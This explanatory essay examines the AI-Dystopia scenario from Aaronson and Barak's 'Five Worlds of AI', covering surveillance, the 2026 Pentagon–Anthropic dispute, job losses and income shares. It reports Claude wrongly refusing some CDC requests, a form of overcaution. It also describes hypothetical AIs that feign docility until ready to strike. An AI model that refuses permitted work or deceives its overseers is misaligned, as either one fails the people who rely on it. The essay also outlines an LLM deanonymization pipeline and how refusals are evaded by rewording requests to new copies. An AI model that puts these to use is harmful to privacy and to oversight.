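# AI-Dystopia in Aaronson and Barak's "Five Worlds of AI"

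## The essay and the five futures it describes

*Five Worlds of AI* is a short essay from April 2023 in which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak sort the possible futures of artificial intelligence into five scenarios: AI-Fizzle, Futurama, AI-Dystopia, Singularia and Paperclipalypse. AI-Dystopia does not require superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds human ability across almost all intellectual tasks. In this scenario, AI remains a tool, but it changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution and makes it markedly worse.

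Aaronson holds a chair in computer science at the University of Texas at Austin and is known for his work in quantum computing and computational complexity, the study of how much computation problems require. When the essay appeared, he was working at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In June 2022 he announced in *OpenAI!* that he had taken a year's leave to study the theory of AI safety and alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act on the intentions or values its makers want it to serve. He admitted that he could not prove OpenAI wanted more from him than his name. In January 2024 he told The Texas Orator (2024) that he was on leave for "a couple of years". Barak, a complexity theorist at Harvard, joined OpenAI after him, and by early 2024 Aaronson was calling him a colleague there. Barak has divided his time between Harvard and the company since the fall of 2025, and in 2026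 he described himself as a member of its alignment team. These ties matter because AI-Dystopia is partly about power collecting in a few corporations, and OpenAI is an obvious candidate to be one of them.

Aaronson's 2022 announcement also shows what he wanted from such a scheme. He had noticed two communities that were hostile to each other, one worried mostly about biased software and the other about superhuman machines destroying the planet, and he thought of their fears as two ends of one continuum. The five worlds include both fears in a single scheme. A commenter called Matt quickly noticed that one camp debates Futurama versus AI-Dystopia, while the other debates Singularia versus Paperclipalypse.

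"Five Worlds of AI" appeared in full on Aaronson's blog, Shtetl-Optimized. Barak announced it on his own blog, Windows on Theory, in a post of a few lines titled *5 worlds of AI*, and credited the older essay that inspired it.

### The model: five worlds of complexity

That older essay is a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo, which Barak had long admired. A comment by Barak prompted a summary of the paper on the blog Computational Complexity, *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004). In 2009 Barak helped organize a workshop on the paper, where Aaronson met his future wife.

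Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) concerns the central open question of computer science, whether P equals NP. P is, roughly, the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly. NP is the class of problems whose answers a computer can check quickly, as with a finished sudoku. If the two classes are the same, every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Impagliazzo also asked a more practical question, which was whether hard problems merely exist or people can produce them on demand, along with their answers. Cryptography needs people to be able to produce them, because a code is a puzzle that its owner can solve and an eavesdropper cannot.

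Impagliazzo presented the five possibilities through a feud between Professor Grouse and his pupil Gauss, who later became a great mathematician. Gauss has embarrassed Grouse, who wants revenge by posing a problem that Gauss can't solve but that Grouse can answer in front of the class.

- In Algorithmica, P equals NP, or something just as useful holds. Grouse has no chance, because Gauss can turn any method of checking an answer into a method of finding it.
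- In Heuristica, hard problems exist but are hard to find. Grouse might search for a week to find one that Gauss could not solve in a day.
- In Pessiland, Grouse can easily produce problems that defeat Gauss, but they defeat Grouse as well. Society gets neither fast general algorithms nor cryptography, and Impagliazzo thought this the worst world of all.
- In Minicrypt there are one-way functions, operations that are easy to carry out and hard to undo. Grouse starts from an answer, works out the puzzle that belongs to it, and wins.
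- In Cryptomania, two people can agree on a secret while everybody listens. Grouse and his pet pupil settle aloud, in class, on a problem that both can answer and Gauss cannot. Impagliazzo judged this world the closest to the real one, as far as anyone knew.

With some informal caveats, Impagliazzo held that his five worlds cover every case, and he described the kind of algorithm or proof that would show we live in each one. Aaronson and Barak concede that their own scheme is less firm. Impagliazzo's worlds are mutually exclusive mathematical possibilities, so one of them has been true all along. The futures of AI depend on mathematics but also on discoveries, laws and social choices. These futures can mix, and humanity could move from one to another. Aaronson and Barak therefore offer extreme cases, make no claim to completeness and assign no probabilities. Aaronson also did not much like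 forecasting. He told the podcast host Daniel Filan that if he were good at it, he would be a billionaire investor and not a professor.

Impagliazzo's essay comes closer to "Five Worlds of AI" in its account of Cryptomania. He wrote that technology in that world would allow strong privacy, but social and political processes would decide how much of it citizens actually got. The same mathematics could therefore support quite different societies. Aaronson and Barak based their distinction between Futurama and AI-Dystopia on a similar idea.

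### Three questions, five worlds

A flowchart at the head of the essay reduces the sorting to three yes-or-no questions.

| Does AI fizzle? | Does civilization recognizably continue? | Is the result good? | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | – | – | AI-Fizzle |
| No | Yes | Yes | Futurama |
| No | Yes | No | AI-Dystopia |
| No | No | Yes | Singularia |
| No | No | No | Paperclipalypse |

The middle column contains most of the technical content. Civilization recognizably continues as long as people own and run AI, however capable it becomes, but not once AI can grow stronger without human data, hardware and energy. The last column has the same wording on both branches, but whether the result is Futurama or AI-Dystopia depends on human institutions, while whether it is Singularia or Paperclipalypse depends on the dispositions of the machines.

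In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls fairly soon. Aaronson and Barak compare AI in this world to nuclear power, which excited people at first but left most of its promise unfulfilled, for reasons many consider more political than technical. Progress could also stall if each gain in reliability requires too much extra data and computation. People would then remain more reliable and energy-efficient than AI in most jobs. AI replaces some workers and raises productivity, but it changes society only to a limited degree, and humans stay in charge.

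In Futurama, unlike in AI-Fizzle, AI causes a revolution. AI systems do much of the work of human experts at a small fraction of the cost. They prove hard theorems and pass the Turing test, in which a machine must hold a written conversation well enough to be mistaken for a person. Humans still give the orders, and hardly anyone believes the systems are sentient. People feel no more inferior to them than to a car that outruns them. AI causes some harm, nearly always through human negligence or malice, but it does far more good by reducing poverty and widening access to food, health care, education and economic opportunity.

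AI-Dystopia starts from similar technical assumptions. Aaronson and Barak give its harms one sentence each:

- Governments and private corporations watch people on a far greater scale.
- Jobs disappear in huge numbers while a tiny elite grows rich.
- The inequalities and biases that society already has become entrenched.
- People lose the ability to refuse or subvert orders, which the authors regard as a central tool against oppression.

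Humans are in charge here too, but few of them have much say. The fourth harm is the least familiar on the list. A ruler who needs soldiers and clerks depends on their obedience, and machines that do the same work remove that dependence. Aaronson and Barak give no mechanism, example or figure for any of the four harms, and they don't say whether a society must suffer all of them to count as AI-Dystopia or whether one severe harm would be enough.

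On the other branch of the flowchart, AI improves its own abilities at an ever-increasing pace, develops new science and pursues goals in the physical world. Aaronson and Barak liken it to an alien civilization, or to a new species that is to humans as humans are to *Homo erectus*. In Singularia, these AIs act like benevolent gods toward people, who live in unlimited material abundance. In Paperclipalypse, the AIs are hostile to humans, or so indifferent that they cause human extinction as a by-product. The name comes from a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

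Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that such an AI would kill everyone, objected in the comments that it need not have a single or simple goal. He argued that a mind with thousands of desires is just as deadly if a few of them require all the matter within reach. Barak answered that the essay presents the single goal only as the standard picture, and that an intelligence facing an uncertain future would have reason to conserve humanity. In Paperclipalypse, the AIs may pose as docile tools until they are ready to strike, so people in its early stages would believe they were living in one of the milder worlds, Futurama or AI-Dystopia.

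### Objections to the sorting

In comments that neither author answered, Daniel Paleka, who wrote monthly summaries of AI safety research, argued that the scheme classifies outcomes and only appears to classify worlds. Aaronson and Barak chose one typical history for each outcome, and because those histories are very different, the categories look well separated when they may not be. Two histories that differ only in one person's decision might fall into different categories. Paleka thought a classification was useful when it helped people decide what to do, and he found nothing to act on in this one. He added that the good outcomes cover more varied cases than the bad ones, although the history of technology suggests there are more ways to fail than to succeed.

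The comparison with Impagliazzo strengthens Paleka's case. People could in principle learn from a proof that they live in Minicrypt, but no discovery about AI alone could show them that they live in AI-Dystopia rather than Futurama, because the two worlds rest on much the same technology. Barak suggested using changes in GDP to tell the scenarios apart, but that measure does not separate these two either. Still, Paleka goes too far in finding nothing to act on. Aaronson and Barak recommend very different rules for a world in which AI stays a tool and for one in which it does not, so evidence on that question would change what a government ought to do. His criticism applies to the last column of the flowchart, where the label "good" or "bad" can be assigned only after the event.

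Another commenter, Malcolm S, said the essay lacked a future in which civilization changes dramatically, with a mix of good and bad results. He cited *The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson, as an example. Aaronson replied that he and Barak had allowed for this by acknowledging that some people might call a future Futurama while others call the same future AI-Dystopia. He had given a similar answer to the physicist John Preskill, saying he would classify a world of cyborgs as Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama depending on whether one regards cyborg life as heaven, hell or neither.

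Malcolm S was not satisfied, and described a graph with the amount of change on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 2, and its value on the vertical axis, from −2 (very bad) to +2 (very good). AI-Fizzle is at (0, 0), Futurama at (1, +1), AI-Dystopia at (1, −1), Singularia at (2, +2) and Paperclipalypse at (2, −2). Aaronson's answer covers disagreement about moderate change, but none of the five worlds is at (2, 0), which represents very large change of mixed value. Malcolm S increasingly thought this outcome likelier than either extreme, but he got no answer this time.

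His graph reflects a further assumption, that harm increases with technical change, so AI-Dystopia is rated only moderately bad. Yet a tyranny that nobody can overthrow could belong at (1, −2) without any superintelligence, and one commenter, dualmindblade, thought AI-Dystopia was possibly worse than Paperclipalypse. Aaronson came close to agreeing when he wrote elsewhere in the thread that a sufficiently extreme AI-Dystopia is effectively Paperclipalypse.

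People also disagree about where on the vertical axis a given society belongs. Aaronson accepted that AI-Dystopia is the most "politically loaded" of the five worlds and that opposing camps can give it opposite political meanings. The commenter he was answering had described one camp that fears a flood of fake news will destroy trust in institutions, and another that fears those institutions will use AI to censor and score citizens. Aaronson suspected that such scenarios usually rest on an unstated premise that society is already a dystopia because the wrong people hold power, and that AI would give them more of it. That may well explain the disagreement over the label, but harms such as surveillance and job losses can still be measured whoever is in power.

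A commenter named Nikola pointed out that the physicist Max Tegmark had already listed AI futures in his book *Life 3.0*. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarizes the twelve entries, several of which have no counterpart among the five worlds. In "Zookeeper", an all-powerful AI keeps some humans alive, who lament their fate. In "Enslaved God", people confine a superintelligence and use it for good or ill, whereas Aaronson and Barak have no world in which humans command such machines. The closest relative of AI-Dystopia is "1984", but there a human-led surveillance state prevents superintelligence by banning certain AI research, whereas in AI-Dystopia AI helps bring about the dystopia. Tegmark's list, at least in Conn's summary, has no future in which AI remains just a powerful tool and society goes on around it. Futurama and AI-Dystopia are both such futures, so the newer scheme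 is more than a shorter version of the old one. Aaronson and Barak did not respond to Nikola either.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly survey of AI news, assessed the essay in May 2023. He approved of it leaving out a world in which people keep control of AIs far more capable than they are, because he saw no good reason to think such a world possible. His main complaint was about the flowchart's first question. He expected that even if the underlying models never became much better than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading system at the time, building products around them would bring a change as large as the one Aaronson and Barak describe under Futurama. In his view, if civilization recognizably continues for good, then AI has fizzled, and Futurama and AI-Dystopia are the good and bad versions of that outcome. He wrote that which of the two arrives "would be up to people". He guessed that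 life would become objectively much better while people adjusted their expectations and kept arguing about it.

In the original flowchart, a stall in AI progress leads to a world where AI's good and bad effects are both limited. If Mowshowitz's revision is right, the harms of AI-Dystopia could come from systems that already exist, even if progress stalls. Dimitris Papadimitriou, another of the essay's commenters, had reached much the same view, though he was more pessimistic. He thought the AI of 2023 was already nearly sufficient for a society of deepfakes, lost jobs and people who wonder whether someone is watching them.

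## Surveillance and the loss of people who can refuse orders

In March 2026, Barak returned to the essay's fourth harm in a Windows on Theory post, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. The essay had not given a mechanism for this harm, and the post explained how AI at roughly its present level could help a government control its own citizens. Barak wrote it days after his employer, OpenAI, signed a disputed agreement with the US military, and he said the opinions were his own.

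### A bureaucracy that always obeys

Authoritarian governments have needed many obedient people to spy on and control everyone else. Barak's example is East Germany, where the secret police, the Stasi, had full-time staff and also used one percent of the population as informants. These people also endanger the government they serve, because they can leak information, warn a neighbor or refuse orders. The Soviet KGB went through several purges to keep its staff loyal.

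Barak thinks AI agents (programs that carry out whole tasks with little supervision) would be loyal to whoever controls their training or instructions, and would not leak, blow the whistle or disobey an illegal order. The government already has a monopoly on violence, so it would not need robots. It would not need an AI as intelligent as a Nobel laureate either, so the argument fits AI-Dystopia.

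He then imagines that AI agents replace the staff of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. He thinks current models can arguably do much of its work already, or nearly can. The agency's leaders order audits of their political enemies, and each agent receives one taxpayer's file. The agent may check the file honestly and apply the law correctly, but nothing in the file shows why the leaders picked that person. A human auditor may work it out from reading the news at home, but the agent sees nothing outside its task. Because the abuse is in choosing whom to audit, it can succeed even if every agent is individually aligned. An agency could let its agents see the whole list of audits, but the leaders who ordered the audits would have to allow it.

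To illustrate how the number of people can give protection, suppose an order must pass through *n* officials, any of whom can stop it, and each independently refuses with probability 1%. The order passes all of them with probability 0.99^*n*, which is about 37% for 100 officials and 0.004% for 1,000. A large enough staff would almost certainly stop the order, even if each member were very obedient. Copies of one AI model, however, share their training and receive similar instructions, so they tend to comply or refuse together. If copies replaced the officials and always acted together, with a 1% chance of refusing, the order would go through 99% of the time, regardless of the number of copies.

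Real officials are less independent than this. They fear the same punishments, and a purge removes the people most likely to refuse. If there were an even chance that all 1,000 officials would make the same choice, the order would pass about half the time instead of 0.004% of the time. A ruler can also replace a lone official who refuses. East Germany, Barak's own example, found enough willing people for about forty years, so needing many people to carry out orders does not prevent a police state. It does make one expensive to run, and it leaves the rulers vulnerable if large numbers of people stop obeying.

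### Watching more people for less money

Staff numbers also limit how many people a government can watch. During the Vietnam War, the US Army ran a program against civil rights and anti-war groups with about 1,500 agents, who kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. Barak cites *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that language models loosen this limit. The study, co-written by Daniel Paleka, the critic of the five-world scheme, tested whether AI could identify the people behind online accounts that don't carry their names.

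In one test, the researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so the right answers were known. They summarized each user's comments, removed names, handles and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent with web search to identify each user. The agent named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

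They also tried the agent on partly redacted interviews with scientists, which the AI company Anthropic had published. Of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agent identified nine, named two wrongly, and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers had to judge these matches by hand, so the figures are less certain.

For larger numbers of people, they built a process with four steps:

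1. A language model extracts identifying details from a person's posts, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. A search program compares these details with those of all the candidates and keeps the most similar ones.
3. More capable models study this shortlist and choose the best match, or none.
4. A confidence score lets the attacker throw out doubtful matches.

The researchers used this process to look for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they set the confidence threshold so that 99% of the proposed matches were right, they found 45.1% of the owners. An older technique, first used to identify people from anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

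These results probably overstate the danger to careful people. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that someone who links to a LinkedIn profile is not trying hard to hide. People who write little are also much harder to find. When the researchers split the posts of film fans on Reddit into two sets and tried to match them, they matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more, with 90% of matches correct. They add that a skilled investigator could use the same clues. The main change is the cost. At $4 each, trying to name the people behind 100,000 accounts would cost $400,000.

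Even if 99% of matches are right, a list of 100,000 names contains about 1,000 wrong ones. Just Security warns that analysts tend to trust computer output and may expect more blame for ignoring a warning than for acting on a false one. A wrong match could put someone on a watchlist that is nearly impossible to challenge.

Governments also have access to much more data than forum posts. US agencies buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and financial transactions from commercial data brokers. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of location history, and in June 2026 it extended this reasoning to shorter periods. The agencies maintain that they do not need a warrant for data they buy. Older software could combine such records by matching names and phone numbers. A language model can also infer opinions from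 what people write, so an analyst could ask it who in a dataset is likely to join a protest.

Economists have measured whether an earlier kind of AI, facial recognition, reduces protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared unrest across China since the early 2010s with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition systems. They found that local unrest led to more purchases, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts also later developed more new products for both the state and private customers. This is good evidence that AI can strengthen a government that is already authoritarian, but it does not establish that language models have the same effect or that AI could turn a democracy into an autocracy.

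### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A 2026 dispute in the United States tested whether an AI supplier could refuse in place of the missing officials. US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used its model.

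In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and bar the military's contractors from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation.

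The talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down mainly over purchased data, according to press accounts cited in Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the foreign intelligence law. But it wanted the Pentagon to make a binding promise not to use Claude on bulk commercial data about Americans, and the Pentagon refused.

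Aaronson took Anthropic's side at once in a short post, *Anthropic: Stay strong!*, and explained his reasons in remarks to a panel at his university, which he published as *Remarks at UT on the Pentagon/Anthropic situation*. He accepted that the Pentagon could cancel the contract and hire someone else, but he called it authoritarian to try to ruin a company for saying no. He also pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since Claude could hardly be both too dangerous for the military to use and so essential that the military had to seize it.

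Several of Aaronson's readers objected that elected governments, not companies, should decide how the state uses AI. One, Hyman Rosen, wrote that people who dislike automated monitoring should say so in the voting booth. Aaronson agreed that voters and the courts should settle the policy, but replied that a government that may lawfully want such tools still has no right to coerce a private company into supplying them. He answered the related argument that the military was always going to take over a technology this powerful by saying that even in the Second World War the US government did not force scientists at gunpoint to build the atomic bomb.

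Aaronson's reply is a good defense of Anthropic's right to refuse, but it offers the public little protection from surveillance. By May 2026 eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had agreed to provide AI for "lawful operational use" on the Pentagon's classified networks. One refusal stops an order that must pass through every official, but a government buying AI needs only one willing supplier, and with an open-weight model it may not need any supplier's consent. The objection also has a weak point, because voters can correct a government only while elections remain fair. In Barak's example of the tax agency, officials use AI against the people who might defeat them.

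OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of Anthropic's designation and said it had the same two limits. Barak defended the deal, though he wished it had been made under different circumstances. By his account, both sides understood that the military would not use the models for domestic mass surveillance, including through purchased data, and that OpenAI would not work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, for now. The company could also build in its own safeguards and place its own engineers with the military. No safeguards are perfect, he wrote, but they don't have to be to stop mass surveillance. He thought it was too early to declare victory and wanted AI companies to test for this risk as they do for bioweapons.

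Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, found the written terms much weaker than this. One clause rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, so almost any constraint might satisfy it. The clause also refers to existing legal authorities, under which the Defense Intelligence Agency already buys phone location data without a warrant. When asked, Barak could not name a clause that banned the analysis of bulk data, and relied on an interpretation he said both sides shared. OpenAI had also agreed to all lawful uses, and the published terms do not specify what happens if OpenAI's safeguards block a lawful use.

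Surveillance is also hard to detect, because a request to sort location records or summarize someone's posts looks like ordinary data analysis, whereas a request to build a weapon may look suspicious by itself. Only the pattern across many requests might reveal the surveillance, and Barak concedes that secrecy makes abuse on classified systems much harder to detect. His example of the tax agents undercuts his confidence, because OpenAI's safeguards could miss a political purpose for the same reason the agents do.

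Courts have so far split over the government's treatment of Anthropic. On August 27, 2026, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. It found that Anthropic had no back door into deployed systems, and that the government now conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a broader law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

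On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

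### Whether AI could refuse

A developer could also try to train the refusal into the model. Anthropic tries to do this with the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which sets out how the model should behave and why. Like Barak, the company worries that AI could let people seize power illegitimately without the cooperation of many others. It wants Claude to act as one of those "many hands" and refuse to help, even when the request comes from Anthropic. Helping a group take extreme and illegitimate control of society is one of the few things the constitution forbids without exception.

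Barak started from a different ideal in June 2025, in Windows on Theory's *Machines of Faithful Obedience*. He believes developers can build AI that follows the words and intent of its instructions and reports faithfully on what it does and observes, though he did not think this would guarantee a good outcome. People can more easily predict and correct an obedient system, and they need not rely on a company's view of which governments are legitimate. But the workforce Barak feared in March 2026 is also obedient. His two positions are consistent only if someone restrains the people who give the orders. Faithful reports could help with that if they also go to a court, a legislature or an independent inspector. Barak says AI can scale up oversight as well as surveillance.

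An advantage of Anthropic's approach is that it does not depend on an honest inspector. Because copies of a model tend to act alike, a model that reliably refused would block an order everywhere at once. But it would have to recognize the order as one to refuse, and an agent that sees only a single tax file cannot. An official could also reword a refused request and try it on a new copy that has no record of the first attempt. If a model refused 90% of the time, independently on each try, at least one of 20 tries would succeed with a probability of about 88%. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, but the Pentagon had been using a separate line called Claude Gov.

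Refusals can also be wrong. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude rejected some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix this. Rosen asked Aaronson to imagine a soldier whose gun will not fire because of a software company's rule. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that commanders face uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses.

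The appeals court's majority accepted much of this reasoning. It noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and it held that the law covers anyone who could manipulate a product to deny its function, even with a noble motive. On that reading, the government has a legal ground for excluding a company that trains its model to refuse illegitimate orders.

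## Job losses, concentrated wealth and entrenched bias

Replacing a government's clerks with AI agents would remove a check on that government and put the clerks out of work. Aaronson and Barak wrote that AI-Dystopia brings massive job losses, enriches a tiny elite and entrenches existing inequalities and biases. Each of these could happen without the others. Companies could keep all their staff while owners took a growing share of the income, or a country could lose many jobs but share the gains widely. A hiring program could discriminate even in an economy with full employment.

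### Job losses so far

According to the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), AI can reduce employment by replacing workers whose tasks it automates, or increase it by making workers more productive, so that employers want more of them. If AI were causing massive job losses, total employment would shrink or grow much more slowly than usual, and the losses would be largest where AI can do most of the work. The Treasury concluded in June 2026 that studies could not yet determine the total effect, partly because few years had passed and companies had adopted AI only modestly.

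Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same US firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and compared how employment in each group had changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

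Employment rose by about 6% across the whole sample and by about 4% even in the most exposed group, so the economists found no sign of widespread job losses. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Relative to its starting level, employment for these workers was 19% lower in the two most exposed groups than in the other three, compared with a 15% gap in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

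Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and employment changed more than base pay. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI mostly to automate tasks, and it was flat or rising where they use it mostly to support their own work.

Economists disagree about whether AI caused the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) rejected that explanation in January, when the published estimate of the gap was 16%. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the US and the UK. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remains when they exclude technology firms or account for higher interest rates and remote work, but shrinks when they account for education. This could mean that something else hurt occupations that require more schooling, or that AI affects those occupations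 most. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. In a summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive patterns, not estimates of AI's effect.

A Statistics Canada study from late October 2026 gives less reason to blame AI. It examined labor force surveys from 2006 to August 2026 and found "no broad evidence" that AI had greatly reduced hiring or increased departures, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Between the six months before November 2022 and the six months before August 2026, the hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace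 people. If AI were the main cause, the hiring rate should have fallen more in the second group.

Hiring in coding-intensive jobs also fell, from 2.5% to 1.9%. But it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, thinks firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew at all levels of AI exposure up to December 2025.

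The Canadian results do not refute the American ones. The Canadian age band is wider, so it could hide a problem specific to people in their early twenties, and Canada has had tariffs and large changes in immigration. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations increasingly struggle to find a job, which a hiring rate for all workers could miss.

Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. Firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

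None of this amounts to massive job losses. Crosby (2026) notes in *A new low for American workers* that US unemployment was still relatively low in September 2026. The gap among young Americans is the best evidence for the essay's claim, but it supports only the narrower claim that AI may be closing off entry-level jobs in some occupations.

In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), Barak gives a reason to think the situation could change quickly. He assumes that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every six months and, very roughly, that the fraction of an industry's tasks left for people halves in the same time. An industry would then go from half automated to about 97% automated in two years, because four halvings reduce the remaining tasks from 1/2 to 1/32. Barak calls the halving assumption extremely aggressive. It ignores the time companies need to adopt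 new technology, and automation has advanced slowly and steadily over the past 80 years.

### Who receives the gains

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the economist Anton Korinek explained how AI could move income from workers to owners. Economists divide national income between labor, which is paid in wages and benefits, and capital, which includes machines, factories and AI. If AI does work that people used to do, its owners receive income that used to be wages, and the labor share of national income falls.

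Workers can still earn more in total when their share falls, as this illustration shows:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 150 |
| Labor share | 50% | 40% |
| Total pay | 50 | 60 |
| Owners' income | 50 | 90 |

Total pay rises by 20%, while owners' income rises by 80%. Total pay would fall only if the labor share dropped below a third, because a third of 150 is the original 50. But some workers can lose even when total pay rises. Suppose 100 workers earned 0.5 each before, and afterward 80 of them earn 0.75 each while the other 20 have no job. Total pay still rises from 50 to 60.

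Workers' share of US income has reached record lows. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That put 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures the share differently, so its figures are not directly comparable. Its figure fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and 52.8% in the second, the lowest since its records began in 1947.

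AI cannot explain all of this decline. Crosby's figure for 2000 comes from a 2017 Bureau of Labor Statistics article that already described a long fall in the labor share, five years before ChatGPT. Inflation has also reduced what workers can buy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) found that hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.6% in the second quarter, but fell at a rate of 3.3% after adjusting for consumer prices. Over four quarters, adjusted hourly pay fell by only 0.1%.

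Owners did much better. US corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion (9%) in the second quarter, after rising by $74.4 billion in the first. These figures cover all companies and don't separate out the gains from AI.

The evidence so far supports a shift in income from workers to owners, but it doesn't show whether those owners are a tiny elite. A chief executive's salary counts as labor income, while the dividends that support a retired nurse's pension count as capital income. To test the essay's claim, economists would need to separate the profits that come from AI from other profits and find out who owns the companies that earn them.

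Barak's economics post is about growth, and he deliberately leaves employment aside. He does argue that AI will not displace many workers without also raising output. He calls a case in which the two effects cancel out a "knife edge" and doesn't think it could last while AI keeps improving and getting cheaper. If he is right, a country with mass unemployment would also be getting richer, and the effect on most people would depend on how it divided the extra income.

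He does not discuss that division, but one of his calculations helps show why it matters. He treats AI as extra workers and assumes that, with technology fixed, output is proportional to *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6, where *K* is the amount of capital and *L* is the number of workers. If AI doubles the workforce and capital stays the same, output is multiplied by 2^0.6, an increase of about 52%.

If AI and human workers were interchangeable and each earned what one more worker would add to output, they would together still receive 60% of output, but half of that would go to the owners of the AI. Human pay would fall from 60 to about 45 while output rose from 100 to 152. This is a pessimistic case, because people can still do work that AI cannot, and investment in new equipment would raise wages again. Still, it shows that strong growth alone does not protect workers' pay.

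### Rules, buyers and owners

Readers of the essay argued about what would cause such inequality. One, JimV, posted an email in which the economist Dean Baker responded to fears about AI and jobs. Baker thought a surge in productivity would be good news, since it would hold down prices and make it easier to pay for pensions. If AI did increase inequality, he would blame the rules that governments choose, such as patents, copyrights and enforceable non-disclosure agreements. He asked how rich Bill Gates would be if all Microsoft software were free.

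Baker's argument works best for AI software. If anyone could copy the best models, their developers could not charge much for them, and competition might pass the savings on to customers. But AI also needs chips, data centers and electricity, whose owners would still collect income even without patents or copyrights. Competition may also be slow to lower prices. The French firms in the Banque de France survey expected larger productivity gains over three years but no significant fall in their selling prices.

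Baker added that most upward redistribution over the previous four decades had been from lower-paid to higher-paid workers, not from labor to capital. The fall in the labor share since 2000 suggests that the shift to capital now matters more than he allowed.

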